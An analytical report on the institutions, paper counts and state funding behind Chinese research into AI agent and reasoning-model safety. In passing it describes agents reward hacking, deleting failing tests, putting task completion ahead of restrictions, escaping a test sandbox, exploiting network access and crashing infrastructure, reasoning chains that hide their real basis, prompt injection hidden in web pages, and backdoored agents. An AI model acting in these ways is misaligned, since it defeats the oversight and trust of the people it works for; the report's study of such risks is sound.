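# Who Produces and Who Funds Chinese Research on the Safety of AI Agents and Reasoning Models

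## The research, the institutions and the sources of money

Laboratories, universities, ministry institutes and companies in China study how AI agents and reasoning models cause harm and how to prevent it. This research grew out of concerns that a small group of Chinese scientists began to voice in the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The Chinese leadership has always put economic growth through AI ahead of safety. In January 2025 the developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose performance shook financial markets worldwide. A month later a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States.

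Most of the money comes from the state or from the companies that build the models. Private donors, who fund much of the independent AI safety work in the West, provide very little of it. The state and the companies may therefore also decide which risks researchers study.

### What agents and reasoning models add

An AI agent is a language-model system that plans and acts through tools such as a browser, code or email, with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot produces text, and most of the harm it can cause depends on a person acting on that text. An agent asked to deal with a full inbox opens the messages, follows the links, downloads the attachments and sends replies. If it misreads the request, the replies have already been sent by the time anyone notices. It also reads text from strangers, who can plant instructions in it.

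Checking only an AI system's final answer misses a lot. In an interview with the state-run Global Times, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief scientist Dong Yinpeng argued that harm can now "emerge throughout the entire execution process". Fangcun had tested DeepSeek's 4.1 version and found it much safer than earlier DeepSeek models, but in some cases it still put finishing the task ahead of the restrictions on it. Fangcun has a commercial reason to stress these risks because it expects demand for independent evaluation to grow, but the behaviour it describes was already known.

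Reward hacking occurs when an agent, trained by trial and error against a score, finds a way to raise the score without doing what its developers wanted. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes the classic case, a 2016 OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game. The agent discovered that it could outscore human players by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race. This is harmless in a game but much less so when an agent has network access and a deadline. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". If that is right, developers can reduce it but not eliminate it.

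A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers can inspect this chain, which may reveal, for example, a plan to delete a failing software test instead of fixing the code. But developers mostly reward the model for the right answer, and this does not guarantee that the written steps produced it. A model can take the answer from a hint in the question, then write a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint. The chain can also contain dangerous detail that the final answer leaves out. Many agents now run on reasoning models, so the people supervising them often depend on a written plan that may not be the one the agent is following.

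### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a draft Chinese standard, uses "security" in its own English title, but translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote "safety" in most places. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a review of government-linked Chinese institutions from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan on the Communist Party's stock phrase about AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan argues that the Party has historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology far more than the technical safety of the systems.

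A count of Chinese "safety research" is close to meaningless unless its scope is stated. A search for AI *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", will return work on filters for banned political content, defences against data theft, and studies of whether a model would seek power. An official can truthfully cite the total for all of these. Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counted only technical work on frontier safety in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and found nearly 15 papers a month.

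Content security is the requirement that a model's output contain nothing illegal or politically forbidden. A 2024 standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, lists more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data. It also includes guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

In March 2026 CNCERT, China's national cybersecurity emergency response team, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make the popular AI agent OpenClaw leak data, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

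Frontier risks are severe risks from the most capable models: help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A minor early sign of this risk came in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) built by the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in a Reuters story in The Tribune, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

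In practice, one experiment on agents can bear on both cybersecurity, which includes hackers tricking an AI, and frontier risk, which includes an AI doing the hacking. Official terms are also too broad to separate the kinds of risk clearly. A policy that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents and requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Those terms would cover a travel agent program that books the wrong flight as well as a system that evades shutdown.

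Test suites also mix the categories. FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), put output "harmful to the national image" under the same "safety and values" heading as help with cyberattacks, and in 2024 it had no test for a model escaping human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the harshest criticism, arguing that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Even if that is right, the label also covers real frontier research.

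### The institutions and their footing

**Government-backed laboratories** are standalone institutes funded wholly or mainly by the state. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city unveiled in 2020, builds the InternLM models and runs a programme on safe and trustworthy AI. BAAI trains large models and hosts one of China's main AI conferences, which it has used to bring Chinese and foreign safety researchers together. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen supplies computing power for many fields and has close links to the Chinese military. Its director, Gao Wen, has written about loss of control. Safety is not the main business of any of these laboratories. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes it as one function within a much broader mission, competing for resources with everything else.

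**Universities** supply many of the professors and most of the students who do this research. Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing, and Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University in Shanghai, all have groups working on the safety of language models. These are state institutions, and the Party has extensive control over their administration, staffing and research priorities. This control does not amount to vetting each experiment, and a professor with a broad grant has some freedom to choose what to study. Tsinghua also houses the Institute for AI International Governance, which does policy research, and CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

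**Ministry institutes** are part of the government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and also manages an industry alliance. Companies take part in its tests partly to show customers a good score. The China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry, mostly does research and support work for industry, and its inclusion in CnAISDA surprised outside observers.

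Two official bodies also matter, though neither is a research institute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet censor, reviews generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading producer of safety research, also chairs TC260's working group on those standards, so he helps define safety for other organizations.

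**Companies** include large developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They answer to owners and customers, and to the CAC when they want to launch. Most Chinese model teams have kept safety and alignment work inside company-wide compliance departments, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*, a Taiwanese news report on ByteDance's decision to set up a separate department. Anyone who wants to launch a public AI product has to get onto a government list, which now has over 6,000 approved companies. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who sell help with the filing, as well as more formal third-party safety firms. Regulation creates paying customers for content security by requiring it, but no comparable filing trade exists for loss of control.

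There are few independent organisations. Concordia AI is the best known, though sources classify it differently. Reuters calls it a research group, while an AFP story in Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, calls it a consultancy. CnAISDA is a network rather than a separate organisation. Its people are employed by Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and other members, and it has no budget or staff of its own. Singer and colleagues found that its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. They also found that it represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models itself.

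### Who can pay

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main state funder of basic research, comparable to the US National Science Foundation. Its mandate is very broad, and some of its grant programmes are relevant to AI safety. A grant can fund safety research without mentioning safety in its title. *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a call for work on "explainable and generalizable" AI translated by CSET, describes a programme that aims to address deep learning's poor robustness and explainability and to support a dominant Chinese position in scientific competition. A study of whether reasoning chains can be trusted could plausibly fit this programme.

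The Ministry of Science and Technology funds larger projects through the National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence", and the state sets much of the research question before anyone applies. Together with the Beijing city government, the ministry also funds BAAI.

City governments play a larger role in funding this research than a foreign reader might expect. Shanghai funds Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Shenzhen funds Peng Cheng Laboratory together with Guangdong province. Some unofficial sources describe both as national laboratories, a status that would probably bring central government money as well. Cities want to build up industries, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's stated purpose is to support the development of China's AI industry, so it may well favor safety work that makes products easier to deploy.

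Companies pay their own staff's salaries and computing bills, and they buy tests and compliance services from others. For an experiment on a large agent, computing can matter as much as a grant, but it is rarely counted as funding.

Chinese law makes it harder for donors to fund this research. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law of the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher cited by ChinaTalk, found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home.

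China has relatively little domestic philanthropic money. Its charities received roughly $21 billion in 2023, 77% of it from companies, while charities in the United States received $557 billion. About a tenth of the Chinese total, some $2 billion, went to scientific research of all kinds. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropy gives $250–600 million a year to AI safety alone, and argues from these figures that the main bottleneck for Chinese AI safety is material rather than ideological.

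The comparison is a bit unfair, because the Chinese state pays for some of what donors pay for elsewhere, and state laboratories' budgets don't appear in charity statistics. But it does show that a young researcher in China who wants to study an unfashionable risk has almost nobody to ask for money except a professor, a ministry or an employer.

### What counts as evidence

Funding acknowledgements in papers are the strongest evidence of who paid, since they commonly name the grant and often give its number. They reveal little about why anyone chose the topic, because a professor may list one general grant under many papers. They also often omit salaries and computing provided by companies. Project guides, the official documents that set topics and conditions for applicants, show what a funder wanted before the research began, but they are poor evidence of what researchers would have done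 anyway. Standards and official tests show what companies must care about, but have much less influence on university groups that launch no products.

The only direct evidence about motives comes from asking people. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews, and ChinaTalk on off-the-record conversations and its author's time in Beijing. This evidence has an obvious bias, because the people who talk to foreign researchers are probably the ones with foreign contacts and an interest in frontier risks. Concordia AI's figures need similar caution, because it does much of the counting and is also a participant that wants the field to grow.

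Company disclosures are the weakest source. Colville found that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Their technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes allowed and in some cases crashed internal infrastructure, but none reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. The Kimi K3 case surfaced in a British test. When a Chinese developer publishes nothing on a risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it has done no work on it or has kept the work private.

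## Counts of papers and research groups

Outside observers usually take their figures on Chinese safety research from a database that Concordia AI maintains. Brian Tse founded and runs the organisation. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024), speaking as a member of its staff, described it as a "Beijing based social enterprise", which does not show who funds it. ChinaTalk describes China's independent safety organisations in general as thinly staffed or financially opaque.

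Concordia AI also works with some of the institutions whose papers it counts. It published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Tse serves with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on safety research.

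None of this gives Concordia AI a reason to invent papers, and readers can check each one in its database. Bias is more likely in its decisions about whether borderline papers are about frontier safety. Tse gave the 2023 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* to other attendees of that year's UK AI Safety Summit, and his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. This audience adds to Concordia AI's interest in showing a growing field. But in 2024, at least, it doesn't seem to have counted generously. It tightened its rule for listing research groups and suggested that interest in the subject might have levelled off.

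### What goes into the database

For the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024. A paper had to have a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors and study frontier models, which in practice meant large general-purpose models, or AI models built for scientific research. Concordia AI sorted models by how general they were and how much harm they could do, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 qualified but GPT-3 did not. It left out data security, the protection of model weights from theft, and autonomous weapons, but kept the parts of security that overlap with frontier risk, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

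The database's scope is narrow, and Concordia AI acknowledged that it misses many safety papers on smaller models. This scope avoids most of the ambiguity of *anquan*, but the database still includes some work on content security. For example, it highlights FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluation that covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

The database also favours academic papers over government reports. In 2024 the ministry institute CAICT published a *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* that discussed chemical and biological misuse and loss of control, but Concordia AI covered the report under expert opinion, not technical research. The database probably also leans heavily towards English-language preprints, because university groups in this field want to reach the people who read them. If so, it includes very little of the work that circulates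 only in Chinese or only inside a ministry.

Deciding what counts as a "substantial contribution" takes some judgement, because Chinese and American researchers write many papers together. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook the UK, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so joint work doesn't dominate the totals. But a joint paper can appear in both a Chinese and an American count, and adding or comparing the two then counts it twice.

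### Growth since 2023

Concordia AI counted about 6 papers a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month in the six months to May 2024. Its report *AI Safety in China* (2025) gives an average of 18 a month for 2024, up from about 7 in 2023.

The most recent figure is from *Nathan Goes to China* (Labenz, 2026), which reported "something like 50 to 60 papers per month" by the middle of 2026. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and had earlier interviewed Tse on it, took the figure from aisafetychina.com, the companion site to the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report. That edition was released in July and covers the twelve months to June.

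The number of papers a month doubled roughly every 14 to 16 months. It rose from 15 in the half-year centered on February 2024 to between 50 and 60 in June 2026, which is about 1.7 to 2 doublings in some 28 months. Starting from 18 a month in the middle of 2024 gives almost the same doubling time.

Growth was much less steady than a doubling time suggests. Output rose by a factor of two and a half in little more than half a year around the end of 2023, then stayed flat through 2024, which is why Concordia AI thought interest might have peaked. If the rate was still about 18 papers a month that December, it must have doubled every 10 to 12 months afterwards to reach 50 or 60. Concordia AI also said that work on agents and robots might speed up growth again.

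The two counts are only roughly comparable. The same organisation made both, which makes them much easier to compare, but the 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the 2026 figure is a visitor's rounded reading of a website. The definition of "frontier" is a bigger problem. A small model in 2026 can do more than GPT-3.5, so a definition fixed in 2024 would let in more papers every year even if researchers' interests never changed. A definition that moved with the technology would keep the count lower. A doubling time of 14 to 16 months is good enough to show rapid growth, but I wouldn't extrapolate from it.

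Labenz also described the rise as more than tenfold, from "just a couple papers a month" in 2023. Concordia AI's average for that year was about 7 papers a month, which makes the rise seven- to ninefold.

Growth in the number of safety papers also doesn't show that safety is becoming a larger share of Chinese AI research. Work on large models of every kind has grown rapidly since 2023, so the number of safety papers would rise even if their share stayed the same. Showing a shift in priorities would require counting all Chinese papers on large models in the same way.

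For a rough comparison with the United States, the podcaster Labenz asked AI chatbots, including Claude, and got answers from 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the US, or perhaps the whole English-speaking world. The range is a guess with no stated counting rule. At the low end, China and the US would be about equal, and at the high end the US would be several times ahead.

Even so, the guess seems low for China given its share of AI research in general. China produced 35.91% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the US 12.01%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). If safety papers followed the same pattern, China would publish about three times as many as the US. Labenz's range puts China below that, however it is read. If the chatbots' estimate is right, safety seems to make up a smaller part of Chinese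 AI research than of American.

### Which groups write the papers

To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, whom it calls "anchor authors". In machine learning, these are usually the senior people who guided the work. A group counts as "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three frontier-safety papers.

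Concordia AI's first list, in October 2023, had 13 groups under a looser rule for inclusion. By May 2024 Concordia had dropped five for publishing too little, merged two at Tsinghua that worked under the same professor, and added four, which left 11. Most were in universities, with a few in companies and state-backed laboratories, and nearly all were in Beijing or Shanghai. They included teams at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, as well as Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance's Responsible AI team.

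The list also included Microsoft Research Asia, so an American company funds one of the leading groups counted as Chinese. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but Concordia AI left it off its map of group locations because researchers based in the US had done the work.

Between May and December 2024, the number of key groups rose from 11 to 24. Universities accounted for most of the increase, while company laboratories went from two to five. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety a primary focus. Meeting the definition of a key group isn't enough to show this, because a professor who runs a large laboratory may co-author dozens of papers a year, and three on safety would be a small part of that work.

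The May rule required three papers "over the past year", but by December the database covered about twenty months. If Concordia AI applied the threshold to the whole period, some groups qualified only because they had more time to publish.

Joint papers inflate the list further. If three senior researchers from different laboratories write three safety papers together, all three laboratories become key groups because of the same three papers. Such collaboration is common in the database. For example, researchers at Peking University wrote with Tencent's WeChat AI, and researchers at Tsinghua wrote with the safety company RealAI. Adding up each institution's papers would therefore count joint papers more than once.

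Shanghai AI Laboratory stands out among individual institutions, appearing on roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk. If that share has held in recent months, the laboratory now appears on five or six papers a month, about as many as the whole country produced in mid-2023.

These counts don't measure quality. Concordia AI tried to assess it by checking the careers of anchor authors, and found that 8 of the 11 groups in May 2024 had at least one who had been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. It called these measures incomplete and lagging. They also reflect a professor's past work, and a distinguished record in computer vision is weak evidence of the quality of a new paper on deceptive models.

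Paper counts are least reliable for companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found a published, model-specific safety result for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The developers may have run many more tests in private. A developer with a large internal safety team and no publications would have fewer papers in Concordia AI's database than one professor with three preprints. Paper counts also omit all classified work for the military or the security services.

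### Which risks the papers study

Concordia AI sorts papers under six labels adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. "Alignment" covers work on controlling what a model is inclined to do, "robustness" covers resistance to attacks and unusual inputs, and "systemic safety" covers wider topics such as scientific misuse, deepfakes and watermarking. The other three labels fall under "monitoring": evaluations for dangerous abilities, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), and other monitoring work, including work on hidden trojans.

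Alignment was the largest category in spring 2024, and alignment and robustness still dominated at the end of the year. Much of this work improves techniques that developers already use. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people rate higher. Another is defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Researchers also took up unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

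Interpretability was a much smaller category, though it grew in 2024 in both number of papers and share of the total. The count is low partly because Concordia AI excludes papers that use small models, which are common in interpretability research because they are easier to analyze.

None of the six labels is for agents, reasoning models or deception, so the shares don't directly measure how much attention each gets. Concordia AI filed research on agents under at least three of the labels. Under robustness, it put work by researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, who planted hidden triggers in agents that shop online. It put a Fudan method for aligning agents with social norms under alignment, and Fudan's ToolSword, which tests for safety problems when models use tools, under systemic safety.

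The best available count of agent safety papers in 2024 is the 17 with "agent" in their titles, or about 8% of the year's output at 18 papers a month. The true share was probably higher, since papers like ToolSword study the same problem without using the word in their titles. Concordia AI expected the number to grow in 2025.

Evaluations moved towards frontier risks over the same period. Earlier tests had mostly covered toxicity, bias and banned content. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, included questions meant to detect self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. These tendencies matter mainly if loss of control is a real possibility. Questions are a crude way to detect them, though, because a model that gives reassuring answers may still act differently when it has tools and a task.

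Most research on the safety of reasoning models came after the release of DeepSeek-R1. In 2025 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* featured a paper finding that reasoning models able to handle images were easier to jailbreak than comparable models without reasoning. *AI Safety in China #21* highlighted new Chinese papers on deception. Editors chose these papers, so the selection shows that research on a subject has appeared but not what share of the total it makes up.

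Labenz's examples have the same limit. He named nine pieces of Chinese research, including a benchmark for deception, a study of models that behave differently under evaluation, two papers on attacks against robot-control models, and two on interpretability, which he believes is on the rise. He chose them so that listeners could judge how closely Chinese work resembles Western work. This is a good way to find Chinese counterparts to Western research, but a poor way to find Chinese work that has no Western counterpart.

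## State funding programmes and what their calls ask for

A project guide (项目指南) sets the topics, funding amounts and conditions of a grant round before anyone applies. It doesn't show who received the grants or what they did with the money.

### How a grant comes about

The National AI Major Program gives applicants the least freedom to define their own research. Its staff organised the drafting of the guide for its first open round of 2026, which the Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence published as *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). For each of the round's six tasks, the guide describes the research, sets numerical targets and fixes or caps the number of projects. According to the official notice, which appeared in ScienceNet's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026), an application must cover every target in its task.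 A team that can address only part of a task therefore needs partners to apply.

Experts who worked on the programme's plans or on this year's guide may not apply, so a professor can't write a topic and then win the grant for it. The professor's colleagues can still apply, because the ban covers individual experts and not their institutions.

The notice came out in mid-June and the online system closed on 17 July. In that month a team had to assemble a project of up to five sub-projects and ten institutions, get every institution to sign an agreement on work, money and intellectual property, and find an official body to recommend it. That body could be the science office of a ministry or province, an industry association that used to be a ministry, or one of a few approved technology alliances. Universities' internal deadlines left even less time. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and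 Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a summary for its own staff, gave faculty until 22 June to declare an interest and until 5 July to submit their materials. The timetable probably favoured groups that already had partners and some idea of what the call would contain.

Research institutes, universities and companies registered on the Chinese mainland before 30 May 2025 can apply, as can approved institutions in Hong Kong and Macau. Government bodies can't take part. A project leader must have a doctorate or a senior professional title, be about 60 or younger, and spend at least six months a year on the project. Foreign scientists with a post at a mainland institution qualify.

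The programme strictly limits simultaneous projects. Someone who already leads a national major project, or a project in the National Key R&D Program (another large state scheme), can't lead a project under this programme. Leaders and core team members can hold at most two projects, counting the new application. For leaders, a similar joint limit covers certain large NSFC grants. Nobody can quit a current project to free a place. These limits leave few places for the senior researchers who qualify. A professor who takes on a safety project gives up a place that could have gone to building models, and that place may be worth more than the grant.

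After a paperwork check, the project leader defends the proposal orally before a panel of experts, and the office selects projects based on the panel's assessments. It then evaluates each project at set milestones and decides what further support to give. This arrangement suits engineering better than safety research. A team can meet its target by building a detector with 90% accuracy. If another team spends a year finding that this figure means little because models behave differently under test, it misses its milestone, though its work is arguably more useful.

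NSFC gives its applicants more freedom. In its major research programme on explainable and generalizable AI, they write their own title, aims, methods and budget, as long as these fit a direction in the guide. But the entry requirements are stricter. Under the 2025 guide, translated by CSET, the lead applicant must hold a senior professional title and have experience of basic research projects. Postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and people without a registered host institution can't apply. These rules fit ChinaTalk's argument that a state-centred system is inevitably "more credentialed and hierarchical" than the independent Western one.

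### Safety in the National AI Major Program

The 2026 round is about AI for science. Its four directions are a system for scientific discovery across disciplines, a data service, a computing service, and a platform meant to keep the other three safe and trustworthy. Every project lasts two years. The programme's overall goals are far broader. They include world leadership in AI, its use in the economy and national defence, and a fairly complete set of AI laws and ethical norms, though none of the six tasks deals with laws or norms.

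One task is about safety and covers tools for detecting and repairing "scientific hallucinations". The programme's office plans three projects on it, out of a maximum of 43 in the round. The task's listed problems include invented facts, citations that nobody can check, coherent-sounding causal explanations that contradict known mechanisms, and experiments that no laboratory could run. Two more apply to agents. An outside tool that an agent relies on can feed it corrupted or malicious content, which is called tool poisoning, and a false claim can grow as it passes along a chain of collaborating systems.

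The task also has "alignment" (对齐) in its title. Safety researchers normally use the word for making a model's aims match what people intend, but here it means making a model's reasoning respect scientific mechanisms, for example by not reversing cause and effect. A keyword count of "alignment" in Chinese funding calls would therefore include this task.

Its targets are mostly modest. The tools must catch at least 90% of false citations and trace the source of data with at least 85% accuracy. They must also cut the average hallucination rate in the main applications by at least 15% without making the model worse at anything else. If the office means a relative cut, a model that hallucinated in 20 answers out of 100 would meet this last target by hallucinating in 17.

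Two of the requirements are more open to interpretation. The first is to automatically detect and repair at least ten "new types" of safety risk, which the call does not list. A team could fill the quota with variations on bad citations, or it could include an agent that sabotages an experiment or conceals a failed one. The second is to judge the model's chain of reasoning as a whole, warn of violations and suppress them. This comes closest to the central problem with reasoning models, which is whether their written steps can be trusted. But suppression may be the wrong remedy, because a model that has learned not to write down a suspicious step may still act on it.

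The three safety projects will run as a "horse race" (赛马制), in which several teams compete on the same task, so the state is paying for three attempts at one subject. The count of three safety projects out of 43 therefore overstates how many different safety questions the round covers, although the two computing tasks get only one project each.

The round mainly funds agents. Up to 18 projects will build agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results in nine fields, including chemistry, drug discovery, disease diagnosis and crop breeding. In its description of this work, the office asks for "safe operation" and common rules on what the agents may do, but none of its targets measures safety. The targets are a 95% success rate on tasks, a rise of at least 200% in research efficiency, 30,000 users and five scientific breakthroughs. Teams with two years to find 30,000 users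 are likely to put that ahead of safety. Agents that design chemistry experiments are also close to the case people worry about when they discuss AI and chemical weapons.

One task includes safety as a topic, and another lists it as a condition that is not scored. The other four tasks cover data and computing, and the closest they come to safety is checking that data are complete and reliable.

The guide gives no funding amounts in yuan. For each of the six tasks, applicants must provide at least four yuan for every yuan from the state, so the state pays at most a fifth of the cost of research on topics it chooses. The applicants' share should normally be cash. A company that provides it must submit three years of audited accounts and a signed commitment, and money from other central or local government projects doesn't count, according to ScienceNet.

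For most university groups this probably means finding a company. A company that sells AI to laboratories has good reason to fund work on reducing false citations, because its customers notice them, but much less reason to pay four-fifths of the cost of a study on whether its agents would resist being shut down. A 4:1 ratio would make research on loss of control hard to take up even if the office put the topic in the next guide.

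### NSFC's calls

In December 2023 NSFC announced a grant programme dedicated to the safety and evaluation of generative AI. Weeks later, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) left open whether this marked a change of approach and gave no figure for the programme's size.

The programme on explainable and generalizable AI has a longer record of published calls. NSFC issued project guides for 2023 (*Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”*, 2023), 2025, and 2026 (*可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, 2026). NSFC's information sciences department also invites proposals for "non-consensus" projects, on ideas that experts disagree about (*国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告*, 2026). The table compares these calls with the National AI Major Program. The NSFC amounts are for direct costs.

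| Call | Projects and sums | Length | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC explainable AI, 2023 | 25–30 small projects at about 800,000 yuan, plus larger ones | 3 years for the small projects | Attacks and backdoors, inside a privacy topic |
| NSFC explainable AI, 2025 | About 15 at 400,000 yuan, 6 at 3 million, 3 at 8–12 million | 3 years for the smallest, 4 for the rest | Absent |
| NSFC explainable AI, 2026 | About 5 at 2 million yuan, 4 at 3–5 million | 3 years | A condition inside a world-model topic |
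| NSFC non-consensus projects, 2026 | 1–10 million yuan each, number open | Normally up to 5 years | Absent, but applicants choose the topic |
| National AI Major Program, first open round of 2026 | Up to 43, no yuan figures | 2 years | One task of six, and an unscored condition in another |

In 2023 the safety content came under privacy-preserving machine learning, one of ten topics for small projects, although that topic is mostly about computing on encrypted data. Near the end of the topic's description, NSFC added methods of attack, defence and repair for adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), along with frameworks for interfering with, sabotaging and controlling models. A group working on backdoors in agents could have applied under this topic, but it would have been competing with cryptographers.

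The 2025 guide has no comparable line. Its closest match to reasoning-model safety is a small-project topic on the basic problems of large models, which includes how chain-of-thought and multi-step reasoning work. A grant for this topic would have been 400,000 yuan over three years, or about $55,000 at the exchange rate CSET used. That is not much for experiments on large models.

The 2026 guide no longer offers small exploratory projects, only larger ones that require an established body of earlier work. This probably reflects the age of the programme more than a view about safety, because NSFC's major programmes tend to start with many small grants and later concentrate the money. Either way, a newcomer with an unusual safety question has no small grant to apply for in this programme. Total funding also fell, from 48–60 million yuan in the 2025 round to 22–30 million in the 2026 round.

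Agents appear throughout the 2026 guide. NSFC calls for agents that manage training data, read pathology slides and design aircraft engines. Safety comes up in a project on world models, which are systems that simulate how an environment will respond to actions. One of the project's four parts covers estimating uncertainty, planning under risk limits and making "safe decisions" for robots that grasp objects, navigate and work together. This is safety research about machines that might hit something or someone. NSFC asks for an 85% success rate and a simulation that breaks physical rules such as conservation of energy no more than 5% of the time, but it sets no target for safe decisions.

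The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises an analysis of a recent NSFC call by Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China. She read the call, which includes projects in fusion energy and biomanufacturing, as part of a systematic effort to lead a worldwide change in how research is done, though she thought the individual sums relatively modest. If NSFC is mainly paying for scientific discoveries, that would explain why its calls contain little about safety and address reliability where unreliable models would undermine those discoveries.

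NSFC also runs joint funds, which it finances with partners. On 30 September 2026 it announced the year's guide for a major project under its Shenzhen AI joint fund, one of eight guides listed in ScienceNet's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). Two of the eight have AI in their titles, and none has safety. Applicants read the guides by logging in to NSFC's online grants system. The public notice gives neither topics nor amounts, so it doesn't show whether the Shenzhen guide covers safety.

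The non-consensus call looks like the best option for an unorthodox topic. A proposal must be important, at high risk of failure, and so disputed among experts that ordinary review would probably reject it. Interdisciplinary work is welcome. Funding comes in stages and can increase, and a project may be extended if a breakthrough seems near. A researcher can hold only one of these projects at a time, but it doesn't count towards NSFC's limit on simultaneous grants, so a safety project funded this way doesn't take the place of another grant under that limit.

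Research on loss of control might qualify, since experts disagree about it and nobody can promise results. But NSFC wants researchers to open up directions in what it calls the "no man's land" of international scientific competition. A reviewer could call the topic too speculative, and also not original enough because laboratories in Britain and the United States already work on it. A proposal for a new method might do better than one on a familiar question. Proposals also need the official stamp of the applicant's institution, so a university that dislikes the idea can stop it before NSFC sees it. This year's deadline was 19 September.

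### City programmes

By the end of 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu had all introduced measures to promote large models and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). Some of these plans called for research on aligning such systems with human intentions, and Beijing's also called for benchmarks and assessments of safety, Sixth Tone reported. At the time, the closest topic to alignment in NSFC's explainable AI programme was backdoors. Concordia AI thought Beijing's measures might be a precursor to national policy, since almost half of the country's large language models came from the city.

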